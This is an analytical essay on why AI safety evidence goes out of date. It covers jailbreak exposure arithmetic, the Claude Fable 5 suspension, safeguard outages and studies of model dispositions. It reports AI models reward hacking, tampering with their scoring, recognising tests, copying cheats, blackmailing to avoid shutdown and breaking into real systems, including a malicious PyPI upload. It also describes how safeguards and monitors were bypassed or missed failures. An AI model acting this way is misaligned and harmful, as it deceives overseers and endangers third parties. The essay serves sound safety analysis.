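If a new jailbreak appears every 30 days on average and each stays open for 3 days, the formula gives an exposure of 3/30, or 10% of the time. It assumes that the open periods rarely overlap. If jailbreaks arrive independently and at random, the exact share is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the formula's result. That gives 9.5% here, but the difference is large when repairs are slow. If each jailbreak stays open for 30 days, the exact share is 63%, while the formula gives 100%.

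In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. The company thought it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that fixing a more fundamental flaw might take weeks or months. The table applies the formula to that range.

| Days each jailbreak stays open | Exposure is 10% if one appears every | Exposure is 20% if one appears every |
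|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 days | 5 days |
| 3 | 30 days | 15 days |
| 10 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 60 | 600 days | 300 days |

A developer that fixes each jailbreak in one day can stay within Anthropic's range even if someone publishes a new one every week. A single flaw that takes two months to fix would use up about twenty months of a 10% allowance.

Anthropic checked its forecast nine months later in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February. The report states that the company had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreaks since May 2025, so known exposure on that measure was zero. But outside testers and bug bounty participants had privately reported jailbreaks, which took longer to fix than Anthropic had hoped. It had fixed all but the most recent.

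The record was therefore good because jailbreaks were rarely discovered publicly, not because repairs were fast. Anthropic gave no repair times, so outsiders can't calculate what the exposure would have been if the people who reported jailbreaks privately had posted them instead.

Anthropic also defines "publicly known" narrowly, as a jailbreak that an ordinary internet search would turn up. The company pays contractors to search black markets and closed forums too. They found no jailbreaks there, but Anthropic acknowledges that they may have failed to get into the right places. If one criminal group keeps a jailbreak secret, fewer people can use it, but it may keep working for much longer.

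The formula counts time from when an attacker can first use the jailbreak, which may be well before the developer hears of it. Anthropic originally planned to look for unnoticed jailbreaks with a second set of classifiers, which would review conversations afterwards and could be slower and more thorough than the ones that block answers live. In the 2025 report, it suggested using them to measure how often people discovered new jailbreaks. By February 2026, Anthropic had given this work less priority because the results weren't useful enough to act on. This removed one of the few ways to estimate either number in the formula from actual use, though the decision may have been a sensible use of staff.

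The harm done while a safeguard can be bypassed depends on how long the attacker needs help. Anthropic expects that an amateur trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for three days would leave most of the project unfinished. The company acknowledges that somebody might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Brief access is more useful for hacking, since one session may be enough to find a flaw in a company's software.

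Attackers can also wait for the next jailbreak. If a new public one appears every 30 days, an attacker who needs only one afternoon of help will probably get it by checking a forum for a month. An exposure of 10% therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten attackers will fail.

### What a repair restores

When somebody reports a jailbreak, the developer can ask a language model to write many variations of it and then train the classifier to recognise them. Anthropic tested this on about 16,000 prompts from an earlier red-teaming exercise, split by date into two halves. Training on variations of the earlier half reduced the share of attacks in the later half that the classifier let through from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation another hour or two, although putting a new classifier into service could take days.

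A good repair can therefore block attacks that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic made the same point about its bounty in February 2026, writing that many of the jailbreaks it had seen exploited overlapping weaknesses. This is probably the best reason to expect safeguards to get stronger with use.

The experiment was easier than real life in one way, because the people who wrote the later attacks were working against the old classifier and couldn't respond to the new one. The result shows that retraining handles existing attacks, but not how long a motivated person would need to find another after the repair. To estimate that, the developer needs to red-team the repaired system, because the old estimate of hours applied only to the old classifier. Anthropic generally runs a separate bounty before it significantly changes its classifiers, so it updates the evidence along with the safeguard.

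Repairs can increase false alarms for ordinary users. In the same experiment, the false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could reduce false alarms by adding harmless biology to the training data. Repairs also can't take back the answers that people obtained while the jailbreak worked.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The best-documented case of a safeguard failing after release is that of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on June 9, 2026. Within days, Amazon researchers found a way past its cyber safeguards, and their report reached the US government. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check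 users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

On June 26 the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. *Fable's return and fallout* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, in which he credited the talks with "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic built a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce.

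The two sides disagreed about how serious the bypass was. The Amazon researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic considered this minor. It found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

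Anthropic explains this by what it calls a safety margin. Its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. The company made this margin wider than ever before for Fable 5. A jailbreak can therefore get past the classifier but only obtain help that the company would have been fairly happy to allow. Anthropic believes this is what happened here.

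The government's reasons are known mainly second-hand. According to CNAS, officials described the bypass as a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", and Commerce acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix it and disable access to the model. Anthropic had initially said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. If both accounts are right, the company was waiting for proof of a serious flaw, while the government wanted the model offline until someone had checked.

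Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these outputs gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. But the outputs included exploit code, and Anthropic later listed exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block, even though security professionals do it every day. So the classifiers had failed at part of their job, although the failure probably did little harm.

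The case also shows that repairing a safeguard can take much longer than suspending the model. The model was available for three days, and suspending it closed the bypass at once. The replacement classifier took until June 30, another 18 days, although that period included negotiations as well as engineering. As an illustration, if a bypass like this turned up every six months and the developer took the model offline during each repair, users could exploit the bypass less than 2% of the time. If the developer left the model running until the repair was ready, that share would be about 12%.

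Taking a model offline is therefore the quickest way to restore safety, but every user loses access. A company will hesitate to do this for a flaw it considers minor, and it may have to decide before it knows how serious the flaw is.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure is weak evidence of how Fable 5 would do against a different technique. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The repair also made the model more likely to block routine coding and debugging requests, which it then passes to a less capable model. *Fable's return and fallout* mentions users who thought the model had become worse after its return. The extra blocking might account for some of those complaints, but nobody has shown that it does.

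Pressure from users can lead a company to relax its safeguards again. Fable 5 has separate classifiers for biology, and at launch they blocked almost every biology question, including ordinary ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The company checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests. But a test of the launch version examined a much stricter system than the one people now use, so its results no longer support the same claim.

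### How severe is a jailbreak?

After the suspension, Anthropic drafted a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks and began working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Ratings run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each step is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Anthropic proposes to score four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
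- how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could get hold of it

The scores add up to a minimum rating, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the rating is CJS-0 whatever the other scores. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass is accurate, that bypass would probably be rated CJS-0.

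A jailbreak's severity rating can fall over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would score zero. The danger has fallen because defenders know about the flaw and attackers would gain nothing new, whereas most evidence about safeguards becomes less reassuring with age.

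However, a low score can also mean that other models are just as easy to misuse. If people can get the same help from Grok and Gemini for a few hundred dollars of searching, breaking Fable 5 adds little, and the scale would rate it low even if the help were dangerous. A company can reasonably use a relative measure like this to decide what to repair first, but a government worried about the total amount of hacking also needs an absolute one. Anthropic's risk report separates the risk its models add from the risk if every company behaved as Anthropic does, and the jailbreak scale would benefit from the same distinction.

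CNAS proposed a similar scale in the middle of the dispute. It also covers a jailbreak's breadth, the danger of what it unlocks and how easy the jailbreak is to obtain. It adds whether the jailbreak works only for a single question or also in long conversations and agent work. That seems useful for hacking, where an agent that works for hours can do much more than a model that answers once.

### Safeguards that were not running

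Counting jailbreaks can also miss cases where the safeguard isn't switched on. Anthropic first deployed its biological weapons classifiers in May 2025. In 2026 the company discovered that the classifiers had not run before that April on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges over the eleven months. These details come from the company's August 2026 risk report, as covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

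The cause was a software setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the system kept no separate record of the dangerous requests it would otherwise have stopped. Outside vendors had hired the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thought someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of them.

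Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message sent on the platforms during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from other red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. That is fairly reassuring, but it depends on Sonnet 5 having flagged the dangerous conversations, since staff read only 92 of those it flagged.

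In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk that its models would help someone make known chemical or biological weapons as very low but not negligible. In August it raised its rating for that earlier period to low. The February assessment was wrong when it was published, rather than going out of date later. A better estimate of jailbreak rates would not have helped, because the contractors did not need a jailbreak.

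The February report had listed the people allowed to use models without these classifiers: up to 10,000 at a life sciences company, a few hundred other users, and American officials with security clearances. Anthropic also regularly sent identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that each blocked the same content. The test was a good one, but Anthropic had not included the feedback platforms in it.

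Anthropic's 2025 report treats a classifier outage that lets harmful answers through as similar to, but somewhat worse than, an available jailbreak. By that standard, the exposure for these 50,000 people was 100% for eleven months, while the company was forecasting at most 10% to 20% for the public.

In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview with no classifiers blocking biological content. The Next Web reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it from an outsider, but the route had been open for several weeks. Almost all of that time passed before the problem was noticed, so even an instant repair would barely have shortened it.

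thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, takes the incident as a reason to change what one expects of attackers. On hearing that somebody had got past the classifiers, thezvi would now think it quite likely that they had found a route with no classifiers on it, rather than a jailbreak. Anthropic also thinks the discovery makes it more likely that similar gaps exist elsewhere.

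### Do discoveries slow down?

If every repair removes a weakness, jailbreaks should become rarer as a set of safeguards gets older. Nobody has published a long record of discoveries against one set of AI safeguards, but one exists for ordinary software. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow*, studied 35 programmes that paid outsiders to report security bugs, using data up to February 2016. Most reports came in the first weeks. After that the rate fell roughly as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since the programme began.

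On that curve, a programme gets about 37% as many reports in its twelfth month as in its first, and about 28% in its twenty-fourth. Suppose people find three jailbreaks in a model's first month and each stays open for three days. Exposure that month is about 30%. If discoveries followed the curve and repairs took just as long, exposure would fall to about 11% by the twelfth month. But the jailbreaks that remain after a year may be the hardest to fix. If each took ten days to close, exposure in the twelfth month would be about 37%, higher than at the start. Anthropic's February report, with few jailbreaks and slow repairs, suggests this could happen in practice.

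The curve is also an average, and individual programmes varied considerably. Twitter's programme received reports at a nearly constant rate, and the busiest period for VKontakte, a Russian social network, came months after its launch. Reports fell partly because researchers left. Maillart and colleagues found that they moved to newer programmes, where they had a better chance of finding something, even though bugs found later paid more on average. A bounty may therefore receive few reports because the safeguards are strong or because the best researchers have left.

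Anthropic tries to prevent the second by raising the rewards. Its top payment for a universal jailbreak rose from $26,000 in 2025 to $45,000 by February 2026, and more than 100 people a month took part on average. Anthropic also watches for signs that jailbreaks sell for more on the black market. The participants work on only eight biological questions, so their results may not carry over to others. thezvi noticed in the August report that AISI had been much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other sources, including the bounty. A fall in bounty reports would be little evidence that jailbreaks had become harder to find if a more skilled team were still finding them as easily as before.

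Jailbreaks differ from software bugs in ways that make a steady decline in discoveries less likely. Correcting a faulty line of code usually removes that bug for good, whereas retraining a classifier doesn't guarantee that no other harmful request will get through, because the classifier learns from examples how to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A new method of attack can also produce a burst of discoveries against safeguards that had been quiet for months, as AISI's did in spring 2026. Developers also keep releasing new models and products and relaxing classifiers, which gives attackers targets that nobody has spent a year testing.

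A developer could check whether its safeguards follow the software curve by recording when each jailbreak first worked, when the developer learned of it and when the repair took effect. It would also need to record how many skilled people were searching for jailbreaks, because discoveries might fall only because fewer people were searching.

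## What makes evidence about a model's dispositions stop applying?

How a model behaves depends on its parameters and on the text it is given, including its instructions, its list of tools and everything it has read so far in the task. Evidence about behaviour therefore tends to go out of date in steps, when the developer trains the model further or somebody uses it in conditions the testers never tried.

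### Updates that change more than the developer meant

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, people were posting conversations in which it praised plainly bad ideas and encouraged users' anger or doubts, and on April 28 OpenAI began to withdraw the update. Researchers had known for years about this tendency to tell people what they want to hear, which they call sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether an update could ship measured it.

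In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in a live comparison liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. The live comparison was unlikely to catch the sycophancy, since people who enjoy flattery tend to prefer the version that flatters them.

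A combination of changes seems to have caused the sycophancy. One was a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened another signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked like an improvement alone, so testing them one at a time would not have been enough. OpenAI had also made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name, so anyone relying on a test of "GPT-4o" needed to know which version had been tested.

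A much narrower change can affect a model's behavior just as widely. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and didn't tell the user. On a chosen set of open questions unrelated to code, the new model gave answers such as praise for enslaving humans about 20% of the time, while the original never did. The effect disappeared when the researchers used the same code but had the user ask for insecure examples for a class. This suggests that the habit of harming the user spread to other subjects, rather than the insecure code itself causing the change. The questions were ones that brought the problem out, so 20% isn't a rate for ordinary conversation, but testing the original model would have given no hint of the problem.

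Anthropic has run a similar experiment with its own training material. Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program called a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can learn to get the score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 real tasks where reward hacking had happened or was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the model did nothing as bad.

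Developers sometimes train models on faulty tasks without knowing it. In April 2026 Anthropic froze its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from reward hacking to misconfiguration. Two months earlier it had discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that had no reviewer, and adding disclaimers to collect a reward for honesty. A few days of training can evidently introduce a habit that earlier tests would not have found.

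Even without faulty tasks, more of the same training may change what a model aims for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied checkpoints, copies saved partway through training, from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's model o3. The researchers tested whether the model did what its developers wanted or what it believed the grader would reward. These usually coincide, so the researchers had to make them differ.

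They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, news articles and similar documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leaders prefer finishing the task. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest. A model guided only by what its developers want should keep the promise in the first case and break it in the second.

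| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues also ran 14 coding tests with harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Later checkpoints sided more with the grader on average, but their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less. This makes it less likely that they had just become more suggestible in general.

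None of these checkpoints had been through safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. The trend also varied from test to test. The study is still a good reason to distrust results from an earlier checkpoint, and developers use such results. As thezvi notes, Anthropic has acknowledged that when it reviews a model before its own staff start using it, most or all of the evidence comes from older checkpoints.

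### New surroundings, same parameters

The models' parameters never change in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models. Vaid preregistered the design, sample size and analysis of each experiment.

Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions were to use no tricks to get past the tests, and to stop and explain if the agent could not complete the task. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent typically wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

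Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In some, agents worked in teams and could open a shared record of their teammates' code, in which a program had marked each submission accepted or rejected. The table shows how much Luna's behaviour depended on the information visible to it.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the task | 7% |
| A sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
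| A record with only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| The same, plus a line reporting that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

A developer who tested agents one at a time would have correctly reported 7%, but that figure would have been useless for predicting what a team would do. Vaid thinks the "accepted" label works as permission, and the agents often cited it when they explained their actions. But the agents could also learn how to cheat from the record, which helps explain why so many copied work the reviewer had rejected.

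Vaid also placed agents in twelve networks of 256, where each agent could see the code of six neighbours and no one's work was labelled. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, against 2% for the rest. This comparison is weaker than those in the table because, after the start, Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had cheating neighbours. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds.

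Much of the change seems to have stayed in the conversation. On a new problem with an empty record, agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Starting a fresh agent may therefore restore most of the old behaviour. Developers could not expect that after an update.

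Models also differ in how much other agents influence them. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites other work in which an older Claude model copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. It is still unknown how often cheats would arise and spread among a company's own agents.

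A simple sum helps to separate a change in the model from a change in its use:

overall failure rate = sum over all settings of (share of use in that setting × failure rate there)

Luna's failure rate is 7% when it works alone and 94% when it works beside an agent whose cheating has been accepted. If, for illustration, these were the only two settings and 2% of agents worked beside such a cheat, the overall rate would be about 9%. If customers moved to teams of agents and half of the agents worked beside one, it would be about 50%. An update changes the failure rate in each setting, whereas a new product or a new habit among customers changes the share of agents in each setting. The developer may not know that the shares have changed until it looks at how people use the model.

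The sum also depends on its list of settings, and researchers keep finding new ones that matter. In 2025, one group reported that some models would blackmail a user in a simulation to avoid being shut down. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who include a researcher from AISI, have since built further simulations in which frontier models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These case studies show that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it occurs.

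Some settings are discovered only through an accident. Anthropic (2026) assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that most Python software is installed from. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 worked out that its target was a real company, but assumed that the exercise covered the company because it had the same name as the fictional target, and attacked it.

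Anthropic then reran parts of these transcripts with altered evidence. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic's August post also describes a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access. So a false statement about internet access can't be the whole explanation.

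The earlier safety tests had never included a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its permitted scope. This gap was there from the start, and no update had made the tests out of date. Anthropic has since added such an exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic says that building tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use is an open research problem.

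### Models that learn while people use them

Developers today mostly freeze a model's parameters before testing it, and customers use that frozen model until the next update. Under continual learning, the parameters would keep changing as people use the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary programming assistant, which learns from the suggestions that users accept, reject or correct, to explain how this would affect test results.

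Suppose an assistant that learns from its conversations refuses to write an exploit, and the user replies that they are a security professional. That is usually true, and the user is happier if the assistant then helps. After thousands of such exchanges, the assistant has learned to give way when people push back, although nobody attacked it or decided to relax its refusals. It may also learn about hacking from the same users. An update gives the developer an obvious date to test again, but these changes are too small and frequent to provide one.

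One proposed remedy is a drift bound, a limit on how far the model may move from the version that passed its tests before someone has to test it again. Comparing the model with that version, rather than with last week's, makes slow drift much easier to detect. Suppose the assistant starts by complying with 1% of a set of dangerous requests, and the rate rises by a tenth of a percentage point every week. On 1,000 test requests, that is one extra answer a week, too small a change to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs. A developer who compared each week with the last might never notice the drift. A comparison with the launch version after a year would show it clearly, with about 62 answers instead of 10.

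A model that learns from every exchange could also learn from frequent tests and become good at passing them. Testing a frozen copy would avoid this, but the results would apply only to the model as it was when the copy was made.

A product that remembers past conversations isn't learning in this sense, because the memory is text that the model rereads, and its parameters stay fixed. Someone can delete a harmful document from the memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from parameters. Vaid's agents also had fixed parameters, though, and a few lines in a shared file changed what they did. The behavior of a product with a long memory could therefore drift well before continual learning arrives. According to the Oxford paper, continual learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale as of January 2026.

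### Tests that the model recognises

A result can also be unrepresentative from the day of the test, because the model could tell it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples from their own work. One model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that. Another, GPT-5.5, treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user would want. Both gave the right answer, but neither answer is good evidence of what the model would do for a user when it saw no sign of a test.

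The same problem appeared in an experiment that thezvi describes from Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had trained an early copy of Claude Opus 4.8 to chase scores. When the prompt presented a task as a test for reward hacking, this copy cheated significantly less and often reasoned that not cheating was the desired behaviour in such a test. The original model's rate of cheating hardly changed, so the description of the task mainly affected the model that testers most needed to catch.

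Recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, the models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. They might have stopped if they had been on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also called the real internet a simulation, so a model's statement that its environment is simulated doesn't establish how it would act in a real one.

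Repeating such a test after an update does not fix the fault. Højmark and colleagues tried to avoid it by instilling the grader's preferences through training instead of stating them in the prompt, where a capable model might suspect a trap. Another approach is to examine the model's internals for signs that it is thinking about a grader. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found such signs in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never brought it up. Evidence is harder to renew when less of the model's reasoning is visible, because the developer can see that an updated model behaved well in a test but has less evidence of why.

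### What safe use adds

Real use avoids some of these problems, since the customers' work is not a simulation and it covers settings that no tester thought of. How much a clean record can prove follows from the same calculation as the lower bound on the cost of a jailbreak. Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of episodes, an episode being one task from start to finish. If the episodes are independent, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing no failure in n of them falls to 5%:

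(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 episodes without a failure, a failure rate above 0.1% is hard to believe. That may be reassuring for a tool that a few hundred people use, but a tool that handles a million tasks a day could still fail up to 1,000 times daily at that rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million episodes without a failure.

The episodes have to be comparable to the use the developer wants to make a claim about. In one of Vaid's results, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem in the networks, which by the formula would put the rate of cheating below 0.1%. On the first problem, the same model under the same rule reached 30%, though the two problems would have looked much alike to anyone deciding which episodes to count. Agents in a network also influence one another, so the 3,055 agents are not independent trials.

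Episodes from ordinary use aren't independent either. If 3,000 episodes come from 30 customers who each run one job a hundred times, they may provide little more evidence than 30 independent episodes, in which case the bound is about 10%.

The bound also assumes that every failure is noticed. If a monitor catches only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), so a monitor that misses half of them doubles it from 0.1% to 0.2%. This correction assumes the misses are random, but they may not be. thezvi reports that the second stage of Anthropic's internal monitoring cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also threw out most of the real problems. When Anthropic ran new monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, those that read the model's reasoning missed it, because the reasoning led them to treat the systems as simulated. If a monitor makes the same mistake as the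 model, it will keep missing that failure no matter how many episodes it reads.

Averages can also hide bad behavior that occurs in rare settings, because a low average can mean either that a model nearly always behaves well or that it has rarely met the circumstances in which it doesn't. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude might have had internet access, and found six runs with break-ins, or about one in 23,500. A random sample of 3,000 of those transcripts would have had about a 12% chance of including at least one of them. Yet when Mythos 5 was in a close copy of the bad situation, it did serious harm four times out of five.

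Evidence about a model's dispositions may stop applying when the stakes are high. thezvi suggests that a misaligned model might behave well until it is confident that nobody is testing it, or until it has a lot to gain. Good behavior on millions of routine jobs would be little evidence against that possibility.

Safe use after release is still some evidence about a model's dispositions. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers would have been less confident that the risk was very low if Claude Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. A clean public record is weaker evidence against quiet sabotage of a safety experiment, which, like a criminal's hacking, would probably go unreported.

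### Why Anthropic raised its risk rating

Anthropic regularly rates the risk that misalignment in its models will lead to catastrophe, for example because a model sabotages safety research or escapes the company's control. In February 2026 it called this risk very low. When it assessed Mythos Preview in April, it kept that rating but said the risk was higher than for earlier models. It had seen the model misbehave to complete difficult tasks, and earlier versions of the model had, in rare cases, hidden what they were doing. In its August risk report, Anthropic raised the rating to low.

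According to The Next Web, Anthropic attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". It added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" and that the higher rating reflected uncertainty. The report included a review, written by Claude at Anthropic's request, which disclosed that senior staff had argued on both sides.

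A developer can reasonably publish a risk rating that its own arguments don't require if those arguments might be wrong. For example, suppose an argument puts the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1% if it is sound, and the risk would be 2% if it is not. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 0.2%. If a series of surprises lowers that confidence to 80%, the risk rises to nearly 0.5%, although no step of the argument has changed. Anthropic's case relied on its ability to notice misbehaviour and partly on experience with earlier models, and the incidents were a reason to trust both a little less.

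Outside readers drew opposite conclusions from the same text. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, treats the increase as a precaution that the formal reasoning did not require. thezvi strongly disagrees that the arguments ever supported "very low" and would lean towards medium. One of thezvi's objections is that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately introduced misalignment as low, so the total risk, which includes it, can't be very low. Anthropic could reply that "very low" referred only to accidental misalignment, but then the headline rating would leave out part of the risk.

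thezvi also objects that the case depends on a model being unable to misbehave without leaving signs. Anthropic supports that claim with tests, which a model that recognised them might have passed on purpose. The company also argued that its monitoring would catch serious misbehaviour, yet it found the break-ins only when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to search old transcripts. That seems the harder objection to answer, because it concerns something that had already happened. thezvi does accept that a catastrophe in the near term is unlikely, and METR's October review also settled on low, though mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

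Later findings made the increase look more justified than it had in August. On July 30, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment published after the risk report, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue and had been reckless about the harm. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier models, but its pre-release checks had not shown that they could become this severe.

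## Which test results can be carried over to an updated or successor model?

Developers release new models faster than they can repeat their most informative tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use Claude with its safeguards removed, while a control group had only the internet. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic released eight models and many specialised variants between May 2025 and February 2026, and did not run this test on all of them.

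Anthropic's February 2026 risk report summarised tests for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model protected by classifiers against biological misuse, and Claude Sonnet 4, the most capable model without them. It filled some of the gaps in their results with results from other models. The table gives three of the tests, with the model each one was run on in brackets.

| Test | Figure given for Opus 4.6 | Figure given for Sonnet 4 | Threshold for stronger safeguards |
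|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial, score relative to the control group | 2.53 times (Opus 4) | 1.70 times (Sonnet 4) | 2.8 times |
| First long virology task | 0.89 (Sonnet 4.5) | 0.76 (Haiku 4.5) | 0.8 |
| Second long virology task | 0.912 (Opus 4.6) | 0.635 (Sonnet 4) | 0.8 |

Anthropic used another model's figure when that model had scored higher or when the listed model had not taken the test. Variants of a model, such as versions customers have fine-tuned, inherit its safeguard level.

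### When "can" and "cannot" carry over

Nobody seems to have measured how often reused results turn out to be wrong, so the rules for reusing them rest mainly on logic. If a model fails a task, a model known to be weaker at that task should fail too, provided both get the same elicitation. If a model succeeds, a model known to be stronger at the task should also succeed. Successors are usually stronger, so evidence of danger usually carries over to them, but reassuring evidence usually does not.

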